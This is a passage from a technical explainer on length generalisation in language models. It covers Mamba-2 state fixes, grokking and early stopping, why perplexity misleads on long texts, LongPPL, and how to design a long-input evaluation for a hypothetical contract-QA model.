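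According to this account, long training makes the problem worse because the model becomes increasingly specialised to the states it meets. To test the idea, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu briefly continued training finished Mamba-2 models with different starting states. They tried four methods for 100 steps each, about 0.02% of the original training:

| Starting state | Result on longer texts |
|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | Slight improvement in the 370-million-parameter model, none in the larger ones |
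| Noise matched to the average and spread of real final states | Large improvement in the 370- and 780-million-parameter models, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model still failed |
| The final state from an unrelated text | Worked up to 32K tokens in all the models |
| The final state from the previous part of the same text | Worked up to 32K tokens in all the models |

The repair worked better when the starting states were closer to those that long texts produce, which is good evidence for the explanation. Its success with unrelated texts shows that the model did not need to train on long documents. Training for 500 steps extended the range from 2K to 128K tokens.

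A model could keep its perplexity low on long texts by ignoring everything except the last 2,048 tokens, so researchers also tested whether models could use distant information. They fine-tuned models to repeat a number hidden in filler text, using 2,048-token examples and noise matched to real states. The 780-million-parameter model then found the number with perfect accuracy in 256K-token texts.

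An ordinary transformer has no fixed-size state, so these repairs do not apply to it directly. The explanation may still apply loosely, because longer inputs can also produce internal values in a transformer that did not occur in training. In Vasylenko and colleagues' experiments, dropout improved both Mamba-2 and transformers, which suggests that the two kinds of model share at least part of the problem.

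### Generalisation that arrives late

Stopping sooner helps when performance on longer sequences peaks early, but some models generalise only long after they have fitted their training data.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The training set contained half of all possible equations. The model fitted these almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps, but it barely generalised to the other half until 100,000 steps and took almost a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

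The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again, so early stopping would have ended the run long before the model learned to divide. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalise. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose at closer to the same time. Weight decay helped the model generalise, and on a related task it needed less than half as many examples as most other methods. Evidently, a setting that speeds up generalisation to new examples of the same length can harm generalisation to longer ones.

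All the equations had the same length, so this experiment tested only new in-distribution examples. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found a similar delay on out-of-distribution ones. One of their tasks was to turn statements into questions. "The dog has eaten" becomes "Has the dog eaten?" whether the model moves the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's. On "The dog that can swim has eaten", moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" The training examples fit both rules, as with the two parity rules, so only the test sentences show which rule the model learned.

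The researchers compared models at the point where early stopping would have ended training with models trained for much longer. Average accuracy on the test sentences rose from just under 40% to just under 90%, although accuracy on ordinary validation examples had levelled off long before. These averages are for models with the best number of layers. Very shallow and very deep models rarely or never generalised, so longer training does not guarantee generalisation.

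In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) also found that early stopping could be harmful. They trained transformers on several tasks whose test examples differed systematically from the training data. On one task, translating sentences into logical formulas, removing early stopping from an existing setup raised test accuracy from 35% to 65%. Another task involved carrying out operations on lists, with test sequences longer than the training ones. Training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 raised accuracy on that task from 50% to 65%.

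Csordás and colleagues credit this second gain to longer training, but they also changed how the model scales its token and position vectors. With the standard scaling, the long training runs averaged only 47% and varied widely. The gain is therefore not clear evidence that more training helped the model handle longer sequences.

They also found that loss can be misleading even when developers measure it on the right kind of test data. On the longer list problems, the loss of some models fell, rose and fell again while accuracy rose throughout. On two other tasks, test loss and accuracy rose together, because the loss on wrong answers grew by more than the loss on correct ones fell. A team that needs a checkpoint to perform well on long contracts should therefore choose it by the accuracy of its answers.

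More recent work has found late generalisation in other settings. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly succeeded on out-of-distribution reasoning problems only after their in-distribution accuracy was nearly perfect. Ordinary transformers never succeeded, however long they trained. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena during pretraining. Neither result isolates sequence length, though the first concerns multi-step problems of a kind that often gets harder with length.

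Training for longer can also fail to help. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small arithmetic experiment that ran for 1.5 million steps. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sum levelled off near 98%, while accuracy on a held-out combination of numbers stayed at zero. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking outside small algorithmic tasks mostly appears when researchers start training with unusually large weights. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, with enough varied examples of how facts combine, stopping when training accuracy levels off works as well as training until the model groks.

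*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a model with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. The training curve does not show which of these will happen.

### Choosing a checkpoint for longer inputs

Neither stopping early nor stopping late is a safe general rule. The evidence for an early peak comes mainly from pretraining on billions of tokens, and the evidence for a late rise comes mostly from small models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning usually involves far less training. If the contract team makes three passes through 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, the model processes 30 million tokens. The earliest peak in the transformer experiment came after about 200 times as many.

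Even a short run can do harm, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already had extensive training and may lose an ability it gained there. Such a loss could not have shown up in the SmolLM3 experiment, because the model scored almost zero at 8K tokens from the start. Li and Wagle saw performance on long questions fall as they fine-tuned on more short examples, although their evidence came from single runs. Late generalisation is also possible in fine-tuning, where developers often repeat a small dataset many times, but these studies don't show how common it is.

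The team therefore has to measure accuracy on longer contracts at several checkpoints. The invented numbers below are for a training run on contracts of up to 2,000 tokens, with 200 test questions about contracts of 8,000 tokens.

| Step | Training loss | Validation loss, up to 2,000 tokens | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 58% |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 600 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 66% |
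| 800 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 47% |

The usual rule is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which here is step 800. That checkpoint answers 52% of the long-contract questions correctly, compared with 71% at step 400. Choosing by training loss would be even worse, because the lowest training loss is at step 1,000.

With 200 questions, the 19-point gap between steps 400 and 800 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point gap between steps 400 and 600 could easily be. If the team also expects many short contracts, step 600 may be the better choice, since its validation loss is lower. A single high score may be a fluke, because accuracy on long sums swung from step to step in the addition experiments. It is more credible if neighbouring checkpoints also score high.

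The same losses could also occur while accuracy at 8,000 tokens keeps rising, for example from 41% to 43%, 48%, 60% and 74%. The last checkpoint would then be the best, and the usual rule would stop training too early. The team should continue training in that case, because accuracy may not have peaked. Whichever checkpoint it chooses, it needs to measure the final accuracy on separate questions, since the highest of several scores tends to overstate performance.

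Averaging the weights of several checkpoints is another option that takes little compute. Vasylenko and colleagues averaged ten checkpoints of SmolLM3, with the restricted attention layers but no further training. Accuracy on the simple retrieval test at 8K tokens rose from zero to 41%, while the RULER score at 4K fell from 83.4 to 79.4. Averaging 30 checkpoints reduced the RULER score at 4K to 43.2, so the team would need to test an averaged model at both short and long lengths.

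## Using loss on long texts as a test

The contract team could run its model on 20,000-token contracts and measure the same loss it tracks in training. This would give it L(20,000), which has zero weight in the training average. The loss is easy to measure because the test requires only long texts, not questions or reference answers, and developers who extend a model's context often report perplexity on long documents. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that in most papers of this kind, perplexity falls as the model sees more context, which researchers have taken as a sign that the model understands the whole document better.

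A model that breaks down completely at 20,000 tokens will have a very high loss there, and the team will notice. But the loss is an average over tokens, so a model can lose its ability to use distant text without much change in the average.

### What the average can hide

Suppose a contract has 10,000 tokens, and 100 of them depend on text many pages earlier, such as a notice period that a late clause repeats from an early one. A model that handles the whole contract well has a loss of 0.5 on each of those 100 tokens and 1.0 on each of the rest, so its average loss is 0.995. If the model can no longer use the distant text, its loss on each of the 100 tokens rises to, say, 6. The probability it gives to the correct token there falls from 61% to 0.25%, yet its average loss rises only to 1.05, and its perplexity from 2.70 to 2.86. Slightly less familiar wording would raise the average loss by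 the same amount if it added 0.056 to the loss on each of the other 9,900 tokens.

A share of 1% is realistic. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) describes a test on 10,000 government reports, nearly all 32,768 tokens long. Only 1.42% of the tokens were easy for a reference model to predict when it saw the whole text but substantially harder when it saw only about the preceding 4,096 tokens. Each report had between 6 and 7,127 such tokens, so some long documents barely test whether a model uses distant text.

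One wrong token can make a long answer wrong with almost no effect on the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for transformers that copy strings of bits. If a transformer can confidently copy some pattern at every length, such as a string of zeros, then at any large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and the perplexities of the two strings become almost identical. The proof changes a single bit, which in a very long string barely affects the transformer's output probabilities. The transformer therefore still writes the original bit, and the loss averages this one mistake over thousands of tokens. If the model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.001 in a 10,000-bit string, the average loss rises by only 0.0007. The theorem covers most common position encodings, including rotary encoding.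 A small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits followed this pattern, as did Google's Gemma 3 4B, though less cleanly.

Replacing the average with another summary may not help. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a few tokens with very high loss dominate the average, and uses percentiles such as the median instead. In the contract example, the median loss is 1.0 before and after the failure. The 99.5th percentile would jump from 1.0 to 6, but in real text many tokens have a high loss for other reasons.

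### Interpolated positions and arithmetic

Perplexity can also mislead when developers compare it with the wrong number, as a test of position interpolation illustrates. Rotary angles beyond the trained range are one suspected cause of failure on long inputs. Position interpolation avoids them by dividing every rotation speed by the extension factor α, which is the new maximum length divided by the old one. A pair of numbers that used to turn θ radians per token now turns θ/α. Over a distance of r tokens it turns

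$$\frac{\theta}{\alpha}\,r=\theta\,\frac{r}{\alpha}$$

which is the angle that the original model used at the shorter distance r/α. If the contract team extended its model from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens, α would be 10, and the slowest pair in the earlier example would turn 13 degrees over 20,000 tokens instead of 132. In exchange, neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair turns only 0.1 radians from one token to the next instead of 1.

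Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, tried this on Llama-2-7B, a model trained on 4,096-token sequences. Each test sequence was a string of random arithmetic problems (addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division) with numbers of one to five digits. An answer counted as correct only if the model's top choice was right for every token of the answer. The table gives perplexity at different positions in the sequence.

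| Setting | 0 to 2,048 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 8,192 to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpolation | 2.09 | 2.05 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Interpolation to 8K | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | not tested |
| Interpolation to 16K | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

Interpolation to 8K cut perplexity beyond 4,096 tokens from over 100 to 4.39, but the share of exactly correct answers there stayed low. That share also fell within the first 4,096 tokens, where the original model had done well. With interpolation to 16K, perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that guessing each digit at random would give.

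The perplexity did reflect the damage, though, since 4.39 is more than twice the original model's perplexity of about 2 at its trained lengths. The figure looks good only when compared with the result for a model that had broken down completely. Averaging over easy tokens is probably not the cause here. The digits in the problems are random, so no model could reach a perplexity near 2 over all the tokens, and the figures presumably cover mainly the answers.

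On ordinary text, interpolation seems to do much less harm. Wu and colleagues quote LLaMA-7B results from the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced the method. Without interpolation, the model, which had trained on 2,048-token sequences, had a perplexity of 7.20 up to that length and over 100 beyond it. With interpolation to 8K, its perplexity was 7.13 up to 2,048 tokens and 6.95 between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

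Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast to how dependencies change as a text grows. They argue that natural language is approximately self-similar, meaning that the dependencies in a long text are roughly a stretched version of those in a short one. Attention stretched in the same proportion therefore still falls on roughly the right tokens. A longer string of arithmetic contains more problems, but each problem stays the same size. The digits the model has to line up are still only a few tokens apart, and interpolation makes their positions harder to tell apart.

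A toy experiment shows both possibilities. A small transformer was given eight items with their labels and then had to predict the label of another item, which always matched the fifth. In a list of eight, the fifth item is both near the middle and a fixed distance back, so the model could have learned to attend to either position. Given 16 items, it attended the fixed distance back. After interpolation with α = 2, it attended towards the middle. Interpolation therefore helps if the matching item in a longer list is near the middle and does harm if it is a fixed distance back, and the training examples fit both.

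The evidence that language is self-similar is more indirect. Wu and colleagues measured how much information tokens carry about each other at different distances. They imitated stretching with tokenizers that cut the same text into larger or smaller pieces, and the curves of information against distance had similar shapes.

Fine-tuning may also explain part of the contrast. Wu and colleagues appear to have interpolated Llama-2-7B without any further training, while Chen and colleagues proposed following interpolation with a short fine-tuning run. The figures for ordinary text probably come from fine-tuned models, so the comparison would vary fine-tuning as well as the type of text. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested NTK, a related method that slows some pairs more than others. At 32K tokens, fine-tuning lowered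 its perplexity on books from 14.52 to 5.79 and raised its RULER score from 0.7 to 59.4. Repeating the arithmetic test after fine-tuning the interpolated model would show how much of the damage remains.

### Confidence and accuracy

Loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If a is the share of questions it gets right, its average loss is

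$$L=-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Probability of chosen answer | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| B | 85% | 0.90 | 0.435 | 1.54 |
| C | 90% | 0.99 | 0.470 | 1.60 |

Model B has the best perplexity and the worst accuracy. Its perplexity is better than model A's because A gives even its correct answers a probability of only 0.60. It is better than model C's because each of C's mistakes adds 4.6 to the total loss, twice as much as one of B's. Veličković and colleagues use this formula to work out how accurate a more confident model must be to match the perplexity of a less confident one. A model with a confidence of 0.90 has better perplexity than model A at any accuracy above about 80%.

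They also checked how often this happens in practice by training a small transformer on parity, using strings of up to 16 bits and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the trained lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy across checkpoints was −0.94, so choosing a checkpoint by loss would have worked well. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with a lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

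Transformers rarely do much better than chance on parity at lengths they weren't trained on, so some of the differences in accuracy between checkpoints may have been random. But the result agrees with that of Csordás and colleagues, who saw test loss and accuracy rise together on two other tasks.

### Perplexity within one base model

Lu and colleagues came to a more favourable view of perplexity. They started every experiment from the same Llama-2-7B model and extended its context with ten variants of published methods. For the methods that needed fine-tuning, they used the same billion tokens of long-text data and nearly the same settings. These are the results at 32K tokens, with perplexity measured on books.

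| Method | Attention | Fine-tuned | Perplexity | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK, trained to 32K | full | yes | 5.79 | 59.4 |
| CLEX | full | yes | 5.82 | 52.2 |
| Position interpolation | full | yes | 5.85 | 57.7 |
| YaRN | full | yes | 5.85 | 37.0 |
| NTK, trained to 64K | full | yes | 5.93 | 60.0 |
| Self-Extend | approximate | no | 6.11 | 29.5 |
| LM-Infinite | approximate | no | 6.71 | 12.3 |
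| Landmark | approximate | yes | 8.13 | 13.6 |
| LongLoRA | approximate | yes | 9.89 | 3.5 |
| NTK | full | no | 14.52 | 0.7 |

Over all ten rows, the rank correlation between low perplexity and a high RULER score is about 0.84. Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a good general indicator and suggest that earlier studies missed this because they did not control for other differences between models.

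The agreement comes mostly from the gap between methods that work and methods that don't. Among the first five rows, the model with the highest perplexity also has the highest RULER score. Interpolation and YaRN have the same perplexity in the table (5.95 and 5.93 in the paper's more detailed results), but their RULER scores differ by 21 points. The average losses of these five models differ by at most 0.024, which is too little to be a good basis for choosing among them.

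LM-Infinite shows that perplexity can improve while a model fails, even when the base model is fixed. It attends only to the most recent tokens and a few at the start of the text, so it cannot look up anything in between. When the text length went from 4K to 8K tokens, its perplexity improved slightly, from 6.30 to 6.25, while its RULER score fell from 81 to 30. Recent tokens are enough to predict most of a book, but they don't help a model find a fact it can no longer attend to.

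The same results also suggest why ordinary perplexity partly reflects a model's use of distant text. For the NTK model trained to 32K, perplexity fell from 6.32 at 4K tokens to 5.79 at 32K, which means the average loss fell by 0.088. If only 1% of the tokens had benefited, the loss on each would have had to fall by almost 9, which is implausible. Distant text must therefore help many tokens a little, in addition to helping a few a lot. It may do so by making the topic and the names clearer.

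A later comparison in *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement with newer models. The paper extended three sizes of Qwen3 from 32K to 128K tokens with five methods, none of which used fine-tuning, and averaged the results over lengths from 4K to 128K. Perplexity ranked the five methods and the unextended model in the same order as HELMET's question-answering tasks did, except that two neighbouring methods were swapped. RULER scores agreed less well with perplexity. YaRN had a better average perplexity than the unextended model (12.8 against 14.6) but a slightly worse RULER score (67.2 against 68.0).

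### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

If the averaging is the problem, a natural solution is to leave out the tokens that nearby text already makes easy. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, do this with a measure called LongPPL. A strong model, the evaluator, first reads each document twice, once with the full preceding text available for each token and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

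$$\log P_{\text{full}}-\log P_{\text{short}}>2 \quad\text{and}\quad \log P_{\text{full}}>-2$$

The first condition requires distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires the evaluator to assign the token a probability of at least 0.135 when given the full text. A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60 meets both conditions. One that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 meets only the first, because its final probability is still below 0.135. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone, with the full text available.

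The researchers applied the measure to nine models that accept long inputs, using 50 government reports and Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator. They compared the results with scores on RULER, LongBench and the retrieval test LongEval. A strong measure should have a correlation near −1 with these scores, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
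|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

These figures come from the paper's first version; the revised version reports a correlation of −0.96. Nine models is a small sample, but the differences are large, and the OlmPool results of Bertsch and colleagues support the same conclusion.

LongPPL depends heavily on how the key tokens are chosen. Without the second condition, it had almost no correlation with the benchmarks. It also stopped working when each model chose its own key tokens, with all nine models scoring between 1.64 and 1.92. A model's own key tokens are by definition ones it already predicts well from the full text, so even a weak model scores well on them. The evaluator does not have to be huge, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave similar results to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.

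Fang and colleagues also gave more weight in training to tokens that benefited from distant text. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on books, this raised Llama-2-7B's RULER score from 42.7 to 49.7 with one method of adjusting the rotary encoding, but only from 35.7 to 36.4 with position interpolation. The gain supports the idea that these tokens matter for long inputs, although its size depends on the setup.

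A team using LongPPL needs enough key tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a version that uses Qwen3-8B as the evaluator. This version found 3,920 key tokens in 50 government reports, but none in one of the reports. It pools the tokens from all the documents before averaging, so a document with very few key tokens has little influence. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) instead leaves out documents with fewer than 10 key tokens because their results were often unstable. LongPPL also doesn't remove the problem of confidence, since it still uses log probability.

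### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found perplexity unhelpful mostly compared models from different families. In the nine-model comparison, the five models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families had perplexities between 3.72 and 4.54, and the four from the Qwen, Yi and Phi families between 5.03 and 5.48. Those four have larger vocabularies, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. Perplexity per token therefore makes them look worse even if they predict the text equally well. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using one base model, and Tang and colleagues avoided it by comparing methods within each size of Qwen3.

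The OlmPool models also shared a tokenizer, but their losses were still a poor guide to HELMET scores. None of them had failed as badly as the worst methods in the comparison by Lu and colleagues. Perplexity seems to be most informative when some models fail badly, and least informative when all of them predict ordinary text well and differ mainly in how they use distant text.

The choice of task also matters. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three long-context models on tasks such as question answering and summarisation, and found that perplexity was inconsistent with most of the scores. LLaMA2 had a perplexity comparable to that of the three models, although its window is only 4,096 tokens. This would be expected if perplexity mainly reflects how well a model predicts text from nearby text.

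### Screening models with long-text loss

Long-text perplexity is most useful for rejecting models. *Giraffe* (2023), a study of early methods for extending LLaMA, found that perplexity rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could handle. Within that length, perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval task to a decline in how well the model used the text. In tests by Lu and colleagues, YaRN's perplexity rose from 2.59 to 106 when the length of mathematical texts doubled from 32K to 64K tokens, and its RULER score at 64K was zero.

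To detect such a rise, the contract team should compare the loss on the same tokens with different amounts of preceding text. It could measure the loss on the last 500 tokens of each long contract with 1,500, 5,000 and 19,500 tokens of context. A large rise with more context is a good reason to reject the model. A small fall is weak evidence that the model uses the added text. If the loss doesn't change, the model may be ignoring that text.

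The team can make the screen more sensitive by measuring the loss on its reference answers instead of on the contracts. Its fine-tuning loss counted only answer tokens, so the model's predictions of contract text could change without affecting its answers. Answers also contain a larger share of tokens that depend on the contract. Suppose 3 tokens of a 40-token answer state a notice period, and their probability falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The average loss on that answer rises by 0.22, four times the rise in the 10,000-token example. The model would now rarely write the correct period, but a loss of 0.32 instead of 0.10 wouldn't alarm someone who had no short-contract result to compare it with.

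Once the team has reference answers, it can also test the model more directly by having it write its own answers. Computing the loss is much faster, though, because the model can process all the tokens of a reference answer at once instead of writing them one by one. The team could therefore compute the loss for every checkpoint at several lengths, discard the checkpoints whose loss rises sharply with length, and generate answers with the rest.

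## Designing a test on longer sequences

Before the contract team generates any answers about long contracts, it should decide what to test and how to score the answers. The claim to check is still that the fine-tuned model gives exactly correct answers to at least 90% of questions that a single clause can answer, in contracts of 15,000 to 25,000 tokens.

### The procedure in order

The team first measures the lengths in its training data, after the software has cut off any over-long examples. It should measure contract length, answer length and the distance from the relevant clause to the question separately, because any one of them can exceed its trained range while the others don't. It then measures the same three lengths in the contracts it expects from users. All the counts should use the fine-tuned model's tokenizer. Benchmark lengths may not match these counts, since HELMET counts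 Llama 2 tokens whichever model it tests. According to *Learning how to Forget* (2026), RULER also uses one fixed tokenizer and includes the space reserved for the answer in its lengths.

The team next splits the contracts, keeping every one longer than 2,000 tokens for testing, along with some shorter ones. A random split would give the test set the same mix of lengths as the training set. Contracts written from the same template should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model might reproduce a clause from its training data instead of finding it in the text.

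The test lengths should run from just inside the trained range to the longest contract the team expects. Here they might be 1,800, 3,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, plus a group from 15,000 to 25,000. The score at 1,800 tokens shows how well the model does the task when length is not a problem. Several lengths should be close to the trained maximum, because accuracy can collapse just beyond it. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), the accuracy of transformers trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep fell towards chance immediately beyond those depths, even in runs that had reached 95% at both trained depths.

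The team then divides the long examples into a development set, for choosing checkpoints and settings, and a final set that it uses once. If ten checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors on 100 development questions, the best would score about 86% on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a separate final set removes this upward bias. Even when long contracts are scarce, a smaller final set of unused contracts is better than a larger one that includes contracts from the development set.

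The team should also repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds, since runs with the same loss can differ greatly on longer inputs. It should report a separate score for each length, because an average mostly reflects the most common lengths in the test set. Choosing a model by its average can also lead to the wrong choice for very long texts. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a counting task, where Llama 3.1-8B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on short texts and better at 128K tokens, but Qwen had the higher average.

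### A protocol with lengths from 20 to 60

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, used a protocol worth copying. They trained small transformers from scratch on adding binary numbers, copying a sequence, listing its distinct symbols in order of first appearance, and a task with nested brackets. The training problems all had lengths below 20, and the test lengths ran from 20 to 60 in steps of 5. They used 32 seeds for addition and 18 for each of the other tasks.

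An output counted as correct only if every token was right, including the end token. Given 1011 + 0110, the model had to write 10001 and then stop. If the score ignores the end token, a model that keeps writing after the right answer can still be marked correct.

For each task, the researchers reported the average accuracy over all the test lengths, the spread across seeds, and a 90% frontier, which is the longest tested length at which accuracy averaged at least 90% across runs. The frontier is often more informative than the average. Their best method for addition averaged 45.0%, with a frontier of 30 digits. If its accuracy at 20 and 25 digits was also at least 90%, it averaged at most 22.5% on the six longer lengths.

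A looped transformer applies the same block of layers K times, and its users have to choose K, so Kuo and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. The "oracle" accuracy counts a problem as solved if any K in a wide range gives the correct answer, but finding that K requires already knowing the answer. The "policy" accuracy uses a rule for K fixed in advance. These are the results for copying, averaged over the test lengths, where n is the sequence length.

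| K during training | Oracle accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| Equal to n | 68.7% | 43.8% |
| Random, within 5 of n | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Learned by the model | 43.2% | 41.3% |

Setting K equal to n gives a better oracle score, but someone who had to use one of these models would do better with the random rule. The contract team would make the same kind of mistake if it generated ten answers to each question and counted the question as correct if any answer was right.

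The protocol has one limitation that the team should avoid in its own test. Adding digits to a sum lengthens the input, the answer and the chain of carries together, so the results show where accuracy falls but not which kind of length is responsible.

### Changing length and nothing else

Long contracts tend to be more complicated than short ones, so questions about them may be harder for reasons unrelated to length. To remove this difference, the team can take questions that the model answers correctly on short contracts and add irrelevant text to those contracts.

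*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* describes several ways to lengthen a prompt without changing the question. The basic version put the evidence first, then essays as filler, then the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The questions were the same at every length, so harder questions cannot explain the fall.

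Adding filler between the evidence and the question increases both the total length and the distance from one to the other. To hold the distance constant, the experimenters replaced the essays with whitespace and put it before the evidence. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral at 30,000 tokens, so increasing the total length was enough to lower accuracy. The commercial models in the study lost much less on most tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved on one set of mathematics problems when whitespace separated the evidence from the question.

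For the contract team, the possible changes are these:

| Change | What stays the same | What a lower score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler between the clause and the question | Question, clause and number of steps | Total length, distance or distraction |
| Add filler before the clause | The above, and the distance to the question | Total length or distraction |
| Move the clause within a 20,000-token contract | Total length and number of steps | Position or distance |
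| Add cross-references and remove an equal amount of filler | Total length | Number of steps |
| Request a longer answer about the same contract | The contract | Answer length |

For the third change, the team could follow HELMET, which places the passage with the answer at six evenly spaced positions in three of its question-answering datasets. The team could place a notice clause in the same way. For the fourth, it could compare a question that one clause answers with a question that requires following a reference to a schedule and then another to a definition. *CogniLoad* (2025) goes further, with a benchmark that adjusts length, difficulty and the share of distracting text separately.

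The choice of filler affects the result. If the filler is an essay, the relevant contract clause stands out more than it would in real use. Text from other contracts is a better filler, as long as it doesn't contain a second notice period, which could give the question two defensible answers. Similar text can make the task much harder. When Hsieh and colleagues filled a 256K-token text entirely with false versions of the fact to be found, the accuracy of Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, dropped by about 40 points. Whitespace contains little to distract the model, but thousands of spaces in a row are unlike ordinary text.

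The team still needs real long contracts, because padding does not reproduce their amendments and scattered definitions. If accuracy stays high on padded contracts but falls on real ones of the same length, the cause is more likely the difficulty of the real questions than length.

### Choosing a score

Exact match suits short factual answers. Suppose the reference answer is "The Supplier may terminate on 60 days' written notice" and the model writes 90 instead of 60. Exact match rightly gives no credit, since the wrong notice period makes the answer useless. If the answer has 12 tokens, its token accuracy is still 92%. Token accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an answer is usable, although it can help distinguish nearly right answers from complete nonsense.

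Exact match can also reject good answers, such as "sixty days" when the reference is "60 days", so the team should first convert numbers and punctuation to a standard form. Many long-input tests instead accept any output that contains the reference answer. This allows different wording, but it also accepts an output that lists every period in the contract or one that follows "60 days" with 500 words of rambling. For the contract model, it is safer to require a short answer and an end token.

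A person or another model has to judge longer answers, such as summaries. HELMET originally used GPT-4o, and Yen and colleagues compared its judgements with people's on summaries of novels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.91 for whether the reference supported the summary's statements and 0.76 for whether the summary covered the reference's main claims.

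The team should count unreadable answers as wrong, but report their number separately. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that part of the apparent decline on long inputs came from models no longer following the required output format. Such answers would still serve a user badly, but a formatting problem may be easier to fix than a failure to find the clause.

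Scores also need adjusting for lucky guesses. If a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy from guessing, the chance-adjusted score is

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

On yes-or-no questions, where c is 0.5, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 on this scale, which means the model has lost three quarters of its advantage over random guessing.

Free-form questions have no obvious value of c, but the team can measure one by asking the questions without the contract. A model might guess many notice periods correctly by always answering "30 days". In RULER's question-answering tasks, as the text grew longer, Yi-34B's accuracy approached its score with no documents, which suggests that it was making little use of the text. *100-LongBench* also discards questions that a model can answer without the document.

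A related measure compares a model's score on long texts with its own score on short ones. In *100-LongBench*, Yang and colleagues call this measure LongScore and define it as

$$\text{LongScore}(l)=\frac{S_l-S_{\text{short}}}{S_{\text{short}}}$$

where S_l is the score at length l and S_short is the average score at 2K, 4K and 6K tokens. Qwen2.5-14B scored 40.7 on average at longer lengths and Llama 3.1-8B scored 36.3, but Qwen had lost 31% of its short-text score and Llama only 17%. This suggests that Llama coped better with length, while Qwen was better at the tasks themselves.

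The test should report the absolute score alongside the relative one, because a model that guesses at every length has a LongScore of zero, which looks perfect. The contract team's users will care about the absolute score, and the relative score helps show how much of any shortfall comes from length.

### Separating a length failure from accumulated errors

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, just as they do over the tokens of an answer. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of completing t steps is

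$$P(\text{success})=p^{\,t}$$

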